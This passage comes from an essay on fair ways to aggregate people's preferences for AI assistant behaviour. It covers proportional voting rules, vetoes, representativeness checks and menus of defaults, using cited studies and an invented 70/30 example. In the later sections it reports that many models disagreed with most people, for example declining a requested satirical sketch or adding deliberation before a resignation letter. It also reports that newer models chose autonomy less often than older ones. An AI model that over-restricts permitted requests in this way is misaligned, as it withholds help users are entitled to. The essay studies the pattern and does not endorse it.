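| Average | 43.5% | 25.5% | **31%** |
| Plain median | **60%** | 30% | 10% |
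| Independent markets | 49% | 30% | 21% |

Under independent markets, deference gets twice the share it gets under the plain median, but less than it gets under the average. The rule guarantees proportional shares only when each person wants the whole budget to go to a single option, which Freeman and colleagues acknowledge is a fairly weak form of proportionality.

The protection against lying also depends on what people want. If each of the seventy falsely puts all 100 points on caution, the result becomes 59.5% caution, 15% candour and 25.5% deference. Its distance from their true weights rises from 22 points to 31, so anyone who wants a close match has no reason to lie. But the lie raises their benefit from 40.5 to 42.8 on the linear measure used earlier. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) notes that the protection can also fail under other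 measures of how far a result is from someone's ideal.

A better truthful rule may not exist. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found truthful rules that do not use moving phantoms. But they proved that the known limits on fairness also apply to such rules if the rules treat all people and all options alike and respond smoothly to changes in the answers.

*Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) makes a good case for keeping the average, even though people can sway it by exaggerating. The paper compares eight rules and finds that the average meets more of its fairness conditions than any other. For example, if everyone gives an option the same share, the average gives it that share, whereas independent markets may not. People who all asked for 30% candour might reasonably distrust a rule that gave them a different figure.

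Elkind and colleagues add that resistance to lying matters less when people cannot predict one another's answers. People usually cannot do this in a one-off survey of strangers. The average also gives each option a share equal to its share of supporters when each person backs only one option. This helps an opposed minority if the assistant follows the shares as a policy, so that 30% deference means it defers in three of every ten contested cases. The minority may still lose every case if the assistant uses the shares as weights to score each reply.

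### A fair share of the principles

Organisers who are writing a document do not need to divide anything into percentages. Suppose the document has room for ten principles. The seventy all approve the same ten cautious principles, and the thirty all approve ten deferential ones. If the organisers choose the ten principles with the most approvals, all ten will be cautious.

The method of equal shares, which the Zurich researchers tested on city projects, would give each person a tenth of a place to allocate. The seventy could then fill seven places and the thirty could fill three. Proportional Approval Voting gives the same result. It counts the first included principle that a person approves as worth 1 to them, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, then chooses the set with the highest total. Replacing the third deferential principle with an eighth cautious one would add 70/8, or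 8.75, but lose 30/3, or 10, so the total would fall.

Nobody has to identify the groups in advance. Any thirty people who approve the same principles can claim three places, whatever their age, party or nationality. They do need to agree to some extent. If the thirty consisted of three groups of ten that approved none of the same principles, each group would get one principle. A group of nine would be too small to be sure of any.

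In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, the score that rewarded agreement across groups would have excluded both sides' favourite principles. A proportional list includes them, so a developer learns more about what people want. But the list may include conflicting principles, such as "warn users about risks" and "do not add warnings that users did not ask for". A list of seven cautious principles and three deferential ones does not settle which the assistant should follow when someone asks for a fasting plan, and a model might follow the cautious ones every time.

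### Taking turns in contested cases

A more direct approach is to make the decisions themselves proportional. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study a series of decisions in which each person approves one or more options. They want 30% of the population, if they agree every time, to approve of the chosen option in at least 30% of the decisions. Under a stronger version of the condition, if the same group agrees in only half of the decisions, it should approve of the chosen option in at least 15% of them all.

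One of these rules builds on 1894 work by the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén. Each decision adds a load of 1, which the people who approve it share. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest total load on any of its supporters as low as possible.

Suppose all 100 people face ten cases like the fasting plan. The first cautious decision gives each of the seventy a load of 1/70, and the second raises it to 2/70. A third would raise it to 3/70, or 0.043, but a first deferential decision would give each of the thirty a load of only 1/30, or 0.033, so the third case goes to the thirty. They also win the sixth, and either the ninth or the tenth, depending on how the rule breaks a tie. They therefore win three of the ten cases without a lottery.

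This rule needs no information about future cases. The method of equal shares requires the number of decisions in advance, and Proportional Approval Voting requires everyone's preferences on all of them. The extra information allows stronger guarantees. Under the weaker kind of guarantee, a group counts as satisfied with a decision if any member approves it, so individual members may approve far fewer decisions than the group's share suggests.

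A user might still object that their request got a cautious reply only because of where it fell in the sequence. The developer could avoid this by applying the rule once to a list of common types of request and treating each type consistently. For example, the assistant might always add warnings to fasting plans and never add them to hiking routes. The choice of types would then matter a lot. If all types counted equally, the thirty could win three trivial ones and lose the seven they cared about. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting decisions by importance, partly because some issues may be more critical to a minority.

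The researchers also tested proportional rules on the Moral Machine data about self-driving cars. Each person had made too few choices for an accurate individual model, so they trained one model for each of 197 countries. For comparison, they trained a combined model on 100 answers from every country. They then created 100 decisions, each with 100 options chosen to produce disagreement, and counted each country as approving the option its model ranked highest.

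The combined model matched a simple count of approvals in 84% of the decisions, although it was trained on equal numbers of answers from each country. Five proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly and left the least satisfied quarter of countries better off. This supports the concern that training one model on everyone's answers favours the most common view, even when the data are balanced.

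The experiment provides less evidence about individual people, because each country's model hides the minorities within that country, each country had one vote regardless of population, and the researchers used the models' predictions to measure satisfaction. They also chose options that countries disagreed about, because randomly drawn options usually produced very similar preferences. Chandak and colleagues call the experiment small and do not recommend using such models to automate moral decisions.

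Proportionality usually lowers total satisfaction. In simulations where one third of voters held different views from the rest, counting approvals produced the highest average satisfaction but left the least satisfied quarter of voters with almost none. The loss from proportionality was much smaller on real ballots from elections in California and Colorado, where Proportional Approval Voting gave a more equal result than the usual count with almost the same average satisfaction.

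Chandak and colleagues also note that no proportional rule of this kind can remove every incentive to lie. Under the Phragmén rule, someone who likes an option that is certain to win could pretend not to approve it. The option would still win, but the rule would count the win only against the voters who said they approved it, so this person would keep more influence over later decisions.

### Minority vetoes

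The rules so far give minorities a share of what the assistant does. A veto instead lets them rule out the policies they find worst. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should permit at all, leaving the choice among those for later. Each person ranks the options and says which ones they find acceptable. A group can block an option if it meets two conditions:

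1. Nobody in the group approves the option.
2. The share of all options that every member prefers to it is greater than 1 minus the group's share of the population.

Suppose there are ten policies, and the thirty all rank them in the same order and disapprove of the lowest ones. Their share of the population is 0.3, so they can block a policy only if they all prefer more than 70% of the list to it. They can block the policy in last place, because they prefer nine others to it, and the one in ninth place, because they prefer eight. They can't block the one in eighth place, because they prefer exactly seven to it, but they could with one more member.

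Approval matters as well as ranking. If ten of the thirty find the ninth policy acceptable, only the other twenty can try to block it. To succeed, they would need to prefer more than 80% of the list to it. They prefer exactly 80%, so it stays.

The second condition comes from the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) lists later applications to choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel, where a decision can be much worse for some people than for others. Dong and colleagues add the condition on approval so that nobody can help block an option they consider acceptable.

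This standard version can permit something that hardly anyone approves of if no group is united enough against it. Dong and colleagues therefore propose an approval-weighted version, which divides the size of the group by the number of people who approve the option instead of by the whole population. If the other seventy all approve the policies that the thirty dislike, the thirty's share rises from 30/100 to 30/70, or 0.43, and they can block their bottom four policies instead of two. If only fifty people approved those policies, the thirty could block five. An option that fewer than half of the population approve is always blocked.

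Now suppose the ten policies are numbered from the most cautious (1) to the most deferential (10). The seventy prefer lower numbers and approve only policies 1 to 5, while the thirty prefer higher numbers and approve only policies 6 to 10.

| Version | Blocked by the thirty | Blocked by the seventy | Policies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 and 2 | 6 to 10 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| Approval-weighted | 1 to 4 | 6 to 10 | 5 |

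Every policy that survives is on the majority's side, so the thirty get a milder version of what the majority wants and no decisions of their own. If the seventy approved only the first four policies, the standard version would still permit policies 3 and 4, but the approval-weighted version would permit none. Moulin proved that giving groups more than a proportional veto always risks leaving no policy. A legislature that blocks every proposal can keep the existing law, but an assistant still has to answer the request somehow.

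A veto gives less power to fanatical minorities than max-min does. Under the standard version, blocking even one of ten policies takes at least 11 people out of 100. A veto also seems safer against harmful demands because a group can only forbid things, though it can still cause harm. If there are only two possible behaviours, forbidding one means requiring the other, and a group that blocked every policy with safety warnings could do as much harm as one that demanded dangerous advice.

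A group's veto power also depends on the list of options. If organisers added two absurd policies that everyone ranked last, making a list of ten, the thirty could block only those two and could no longer block the most cautious serious policy. With a short list, small groups may have no veto at all. If there are four possible replies, the standard version lets a group block even its least favourite only if the group is more than a quarter of the population.

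*k-Approval Veto* (2025) makes the strength of the veto adjustable, through a family of voting rules that range from giving the majority more power to giving minorities more protection. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the idea to choosing several options together, which would be useful for a list of principles.

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, including OpenAI's CoVal data, in which participants ranked four replies to each of 319 prompts and could mark any reply as unacceptable. For 50 prompts, requiring majority approval let through at least one reply that a group could have blocked under the standard veto. For 52 prompts, the standard veto let through a reply that fewer than half of the participants approved. In data from a survey about priorities for kidney transplants, majority approval failed to protect a minority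 in 37 of 60 cases, and the standard veto let through options without majority support in all 60.

Dong and colleagues had already proved that the approval-weighted version could not fail in either way, and in the experiments it never did. The experiments are more useful as evidence that the simpler rules fail on real answers. They do not show whether people would be happier with the replies that remained. In 175 of the CoVal cases, at least one reply had everyone's approval, so a developer could have avoided the dispute by choosing it. Some of that approval may mean little, because participants did not have to mark replies they disliked.

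The tests also rely on people answering honestly. A group that knew the rule could call every option except its favourite unacceptable, and Dong and colleagues leave open how well their rules would resist this.

### Which compromise people prefer

We can work out mathematically what each rule does, but people may disagree about which result is fair. Moore and colleagues asked American adults on Mechanical Turk to choose the best compromise among three health proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The table shows one of their examples. The numbers are reductions in the average cost of a medical visit.

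| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

The second proposal saves the most money in total but gives one group almost nothing. When different proposals had the highest sum and the highest Nash product, participants preferred the one with the highest Nash product. It received 54% of the answers when people saw only the numbers and between 67% and 76% when they also saw charts. The proposal with the highest sum received between 11% and 18%. Few people chose it even when a chart made its larger total easy to see.

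Participants found the numbers hard to compare without charts. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of those without charts chose it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The charts made the answers more reliable, but most organisers will not have outcomes simple enough to chart.

Moore and colleagues also report that people preferred the Nash product to a max-min rule, which gives some support to a compromise between the highest total and complete protection of the worst-off. Earlier studies they cite found that people preferred the highest total to max-min, so it seems better established that people dislike max-min than that they favor any one alternative. Because all the groups were the same size, the experiment does not show how much people think a 30% minority should get when it disagrees with a 70% majority. The participants also belonged to none of the groups,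 and might judge differently if they did.

Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, had participants make real decisions for others. In the main experiment, participants saw how five people ranked the options and then assigned those people work tasks. Few followed the majority. Most chose as if each place in a ranking earned points, and more than 60% cared more about avoiding options people ranked low than about choosing options people ranked high. Further experiments in the United States and Sweden gave very similar results, despite the countries' different political traditions.

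These participants might well choose candour for the 100 people in the example, because everyone ranks it second. It would win if a second place earned more than 70% as many points as a first place and a last place earned none. But rankings do not measure how little candour is worth to either group. On the linear measure, pure candour is worth 30 to each of the 70 people in the majority and 15 to each of the 30 in the minority, while the max-min mix of caution and deference is worth 38 to everyone.

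## Checking who a result leaves out

Even a proportional rule cannot help people whose answers the organisers never collected. Before publishing a result, organisers can run four checks in this order.

| Check | What to examine | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | The people who finished and whose answers counted, compared with the people the system will affect | A group is much smaller in the sample than in the population, or too small to report separately |
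| How answers spread around the mean | Each person's distance from the mean profile, and the share of people who put each value first | Few people are near the mean, or they form separate clusters |
| Contested cases won | How often the system gives the reply each group prefers when groups disagree | A group wins far less often than its share of the population |
| Change of format or rule | The same answers under another rule, and some of the same people in another format | The leading value changes, or a group's influence rises or falls sharply |

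### Who took part

A sample that is representative at the start can become unrepresentative later. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) describes a study in Singapore whose participants matched the national population in the first survey, but not during the online discussion that followed. Organisers should therefore compare both the people they invited and the people who finished with the population.

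Matching a sample to the population by age and gender may not be enough. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that gender, education and cultural region were most consistently linked to what people ask of AI. For example, people with graduate or professional degrees were more likely to ask for truthfulness and less likely to ask for politeness. A sample with too many of them would overstate the demand for truthfulness and understate the demand for politeness, even if its mix of ages was right.

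In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a more representative panel produces a different model. From 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset, they used an algorithm for selecting citizens' assemblies to pick 145 who matched American adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They trained small Llama models on the preferences of either the panel or all 1,394 raters. They asked the models 3,000 questions based on the 75 public principles from Anthropic and CIP's 2023 exercise, and GPT-5.2 ranked the replies. In the largest size tested, the panel's model beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time.

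The result is encouraging, but representativeness may not explain much of it. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The team also trained a model on everyone's answers, weighting each person by their chance of selection, and it beat the unweighted model only 52.0% of the time. Sana and colleagues prove that this weighting has the same training objective as the average over all the panels the algorithm might have drawn. If representativeness alone produced the gain, training on the panel and training on the weighted answers should have worked about equally well. The panel's larger gain could come from the particular 145 people in the one panel they used. Training on several panels, including some drawn at random, would help show whether it does.

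A representative sample also doesn't stop the majority from deciding the result, because training still averages over the people in the sample. Suppose only 10% of a rater pool held the deferential weights that 30% of the invented population holds. Correcting the sample would raise the average weight on deference from 17 to 31, but the average weight on caution would still be higher, at 43.5. The assistant would add warnings to the fasting plan either way. Sana and colleagues' test was also unlikely to reveal a neglected minority, because the 75 principles had already been filtered to remove contested ones.

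### People affected by the decision

A national sample can have the right proportions and still contain few of the people a decision affects most. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) studied this problem in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (*Nature Communications*). They asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept an AI system that decided benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more claims.

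In the first two surveys, people saw combinations of speed and error and answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The researchers randomly assigned some to answer for themselves and others to imagine being in the other group.

| Sample | Claimants' support for AI, compared with non-claimants' | Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | Claimants' guesses about non-claimants |
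|---|---|---|---|
| US, 987 people | 5.9 points lower | **6.4 points too high** | 4.8 points too low |
| UK, 1,462 people | 5.7 points lower | **4.2 points too high** | 0.9 points too low, which could be chance |

American non-claimants who imagined being claimants came no closer to claimants' real views than non-claimants who answered for themselves. In Britain, imagining the other group's views closed only about a quarter of the gap, even though participants earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. The researchers found no credible evidence that knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits made guesses more accurate.

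In a third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while the two groups differed much less on accuracy. Claimants too misjudged the other group, underestimating how much non-claimants cared about accuracy. So the evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them is more mixed than the British result suggests.

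The gaps are modest, and both groups liked speed and disliked errors, so claimants are not an opposed minority as the thirty are. But about 21% of the Americans who answered for themselves were claimants, so the overall average is roughly one point from the non-claimants' average and nearly five from the claimants'. Someone who read only the overall average would overestimate how willing claimants were to have an AI decide their claims.

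This is a good reason to report affected people's answers separately. For the fasting plan, those affected might include people who have had eating disorders, who could want more warnings than everyone else. If this group makes up 2% of a sample of 1,000, it has only 20 people, and the margin of error on a percentage could be about 22 points either way. Recruiting 200 would reduce that to about seven points. The organisers could then weight the group's answers back to 2% when calculating the overall result.

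*Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the legal scholar John Hart Ely's idea of virtual representation to AI. The idea is roughly that people with power must also represent the interests of minorities who lack it. The welfare surveys suggest that people can sincerely try to take a minority's side and still misjudge what it wants. Reporting each group's answers separately makes such mistakes easier to spot, but it doesn't settle how much weight the affected group should get, since taxpayers also have a stake in how a benefits system works.

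### How answers spread around the mean

The mean profile would be the same if all 100 people held those weights, but nobody is close to it. The 30 people in the smaller group are more than twice as far from it as the other 70.

Organisers should measure who a result leaves out using the original answers, because a summary could already have dropped a small cluster of opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models that summarised 1,000 Americans' opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Every model covered opinions less well when they came from people who considered themselves in the minority.

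*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much an average can hide. It compares how 1,649 American adults and 23 AI models prioritize five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity), using one scenario for each of the ten possible pairs. In the scenario for autonomy and helpfulness, a user with little savings wants a resignation letter after a bad day at work, and the assistant can either write it at once (autonomy) or first go through the practical consequences (helpfulness).

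Participants answered every scenario twice, and each value's weight is its share of their consistent choices. Individual profiles look much less uniform than the mean weights, which the researchers describe as close to 0.20 for four of the values and 0.16 for equity. The means alone might suggest that people want an evenly balanced assistant.

| Value | People who put it first | Average lead over their second value | Models that put it first |
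|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | **32.6%** | 0.079 | **9** |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0.078 | 0 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 0.113 | 7 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0.154 | 0 |
| Equity | 7.6% | **0.203** | 7 |

Equity has the fewest supporters, but they put it furthest ahead of their second choice, and Mitic and colleagues conclude that these supporters "care sharply". Ties could explain part of this difference. With at most ten usable answers, a person's top value either ties with the second or leads it by at least 0.1. The average lead among people counted under safety is 0.079, so at least a fifth of them had a tie for first place.

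Mitic and colleagues do not say how they assigned these people. If their software took whichever tied value came first on the list, safety would have gained many people with no real preference for it, and equity, which came last, would have gained none. The leads rise almost steadily from the top of the list to the bottom, as we would expect if the software did this, but that does not prove it did. Organisers should report ties separately.

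The sample has limits too. All four researchers list Kera Health Platforms as their affiliation, and they found participants through Prolific, an online survey site. They recruited at least 100 people from each of five political groups, but political identity had little connection with which value people put first. People who were more comfortable with technology gave autonomy slightly less weight, so an online sample could underestimate the demand for it. The team plans to repeat the study in Africa, Europe, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

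### Contested cases won

For the third check, organisers can take a random sample of real requests and ask members of each group which reply they prefer. They keep the requests on which most members of one group disagree with most members of another, then count how often the assistant gives each group's preferred reply. This check does not assume, as the formula based on angles does, that every kind of dispute is equally common.

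A minority of 30% should win about 30 of 100 contested cases, though the number would usually vary by chance between 21 and 39. Ten cases are too few to check this, because a group with a 30% chance of winning each case would win one or none about 15% of the time. Organisers should also count important and trivial cases separately.

This check sometimes shows that a result leaves out the majority. Mitic and colleagues gave their scenarios to the 23 models, each in 21 wordings. In one scenario, a user asks for a satirical sketch that exaggerates male stereotypes. Among people who answered consistently, 74% wanted the assistant to write it as requested, but only 30% of the models' consistent answers were the same. Mitic and colleagues count three scenarios in which most model answers disagreed with most people. Their table shows five in which fewer than half of the model answers matched the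 human majority.

Newer models also chose autonomy less often than older ones in five of the six model families, with Grok as the exception. Most of the decline came in the resignation and satire scenarios, where little was at risk. DeepSeek's models went from choosing autonomy in 18 of 27 answers to 1 of 35, while the decline in Claude's was small enough to be due to chance. The main statistical test suggests a real trend (p = 0.013), but a version that counted all six families equally was not significant (p = 0.18). Two families had only two versions each, so they provide little evidence of a trend.

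### Changing the format or the rule

The participants' top priority depends on how the researchers count. Safety leads when they count how many participants put each value first. When they count only which value the majority preferred in each pair, honesty beats all four others, safety, helpfulness and autonomy each beat two, and equity beats none. Honesty also has the highest average weight, about 0.24 when calculated from the published results for each pair. An organiser could reasonably report that equity came last in this sample, but not that safety came first.

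Each pair of values also had only one scenario, so a different one might have changed the result. Most people who favoured autonomy for the satirical sketch opposed it for the resignation letter. Among the 504 participants with ten usable answers, only 22.6% chose as if they had one consistent ranking of the values, compared with 11.7% expected from random answers. Many participants' "first priority" may therefore mean little.

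The format has a bigger effect on another of the paper's claims, that no model gives any value more than half of its weight. The highest weight was 0.394, for safety in GPT-5. But with ten pairs, no weight can exceed 0.4 unless the researchers drop inconsistent answers, and none can exceed 0.5 unless they keep fewer than 80% of a model's answers. They kept more than 80% for 16 of the 23 models, so those 16 could not have shown a majority weight even if they had chosen the same value every time it appeared.

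GPT-5's weight of 0.394 means that the model chose safety in at least 82% of the comparisons that offered it, although the number looks moderate. The appendices test other ways of estimating the weights and of excluding inconsistent models, but don't discuss the limit. The limit also applies to people, so the claim is poor evidence of a gap between what people want and what models provide.

The finding that no model puts autonomy first is more reliable, because it depends on the order of a model's weights and not on their size. To check it, the researchers simulated giving the models only as many questions as the human participants had. In 96.7% of these simulations, no model put autonomy first, but the same was true of helpfulness in only 17%. The paper describes 37.2% of participants as "constitutionally homeless", meaning that no model shares their first priority. That figure is more convincing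 for the half of this group who put autonomy first than for the half who put helpfulness first.

### A small menu of defaults

Mitic and colleagues also ask whether developers could serve people better with a few distinct defaults. They measure each person's regret, which is the benefit of that person's ideal default minus the benefit of the best available default. Benefit is the linear measure used earlier to compare policies, so the ideal default gives all the weight to the person's top value.

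For example, one of the thirty would get a benefit of 80 from pure deference but only 15.5 from a default with the majority's weights, a regret of 64.5. One of the seventy would have a regret of 14 (60 minus 46), even though that default matches their weights exactly.

The table shows regret on the study's scale from 0 to 1, assuming everyone uses the default that suits them best. Each default in the small menus puts all its weight on one value.

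| Menu | Average regret | Average regret in the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 models | 0.140 | 0.201 |
| Honesty; autonomy | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| Autonomy; equity | 0.102 | 0.152 |
| Safety; honesty; autonomy | **0.032** | 0.215 |
| Honesty; autonomy; equity | 0.045 | **0.093** |

The paper's main result is that two defaults, one for honesty and one for autonomy, cut average regret by 47% compared with all 23 models. The table also shows that the menu with the lowest average regret can serve a small group badly. With three defaults, replacing safety with equity raises average regret slightly but more than halves the regret of the worst-served group.

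However, the comparison gives the small menus an unfair advantage. Their defaults put a weight of 1 on a single value, while the format would give even a model that always favored one value a weight of only about 0.4 on it. If the honesty and autonomy defaults instead had 0.4 on their own value and 0.15 on each of the others, their regret, calculated from the published averages, would be about 0.15, slightly worse than that of the 23 models. Even a menu of five such defaults, one for each value, would have a regret of about 0.13.

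Another test in the appendices is more persuasive. It assumes that people want a default close to their own weights, and measures the distance between the two. Single-value defaults do badly, with an average distance of 0.817 for the best pair, compared with 0.226 for the 23 models. But three mixed defaults, chosen to suit the participants, average 0.217, and two average 0.235. One of the mixed defaults gives autonomy a weight of 0.31, about twice the weight any real model gives it.

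A single default with the average participant's weights has a distance of 0.274, so moving from one default to three brings people about a fifth closer to what they want. This benefit is smaller than the headline suggests, but it doesn't require an assistant that cares about only one thing. Some of the remaining distance is probably noise, since each person's weights come from ten or fewer usable answers.

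### One default or several

The main argument for offering several defaults is that groups no longer have to compete for one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging serves a user who may not exist, and none of the 100 people is that user. If they could choose between a cautious assistant and a deferential one, both groups would get the reply they wanted to the fasting plan, which is impossible with a single default.

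Training a separate model for every user would go further, but Halpern and colleagues consider this infeasible because each person provides too little data. They describe methods that train a few models for segments of the population, or that adjust a shared model to each user after learning from a handful of that person's choices.

Developers who offer a few defaults have to decide whom those defaults should serve. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes a proportional method for choosing which positions to represent on a political issue. With k positions and n people, it guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people with similar views. If developers chose defaults for the 100 people this way, two defaults would guarantee representation only to groups of at least 50, and three only to groups of at least 34. The thirty would need four defaults to be sure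 that one suited them.

Many people will keep the preselected option, so each person also needs to start with the right default. Developers could ask a few questions at the start, though some people would skip them. Guessing the right default from someone's age or nationality is riskier. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models built around explicit groups need checks for whether they amplify stereotypes. They also need checks within each group, because a default for "older users" could fail a minority of older users just as a shared default fails the thirty.

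Each default also needs its own safety testing and monitoring. Mitic and colleagues think this extra work helps explain why developers offer so little variety. The same hard rules would have to apply to every default, or people with dangerous requests could choose the most permissive one.

For requests that mostly affect the person asking, two or three moderate defaults still seem better than one, provided that users can see the choice and change it easily. They don't help when a decision affects other people. In one of the study's scenarios, an AI system approves loans, and its error rates and approval rates matter to applicants who have no say in its settings. Letting each bank choose between safety and equity would still leave those applicants without a say. Decisions like this need one shared rule, so for them it matters more who took part and how often each group gets its way.
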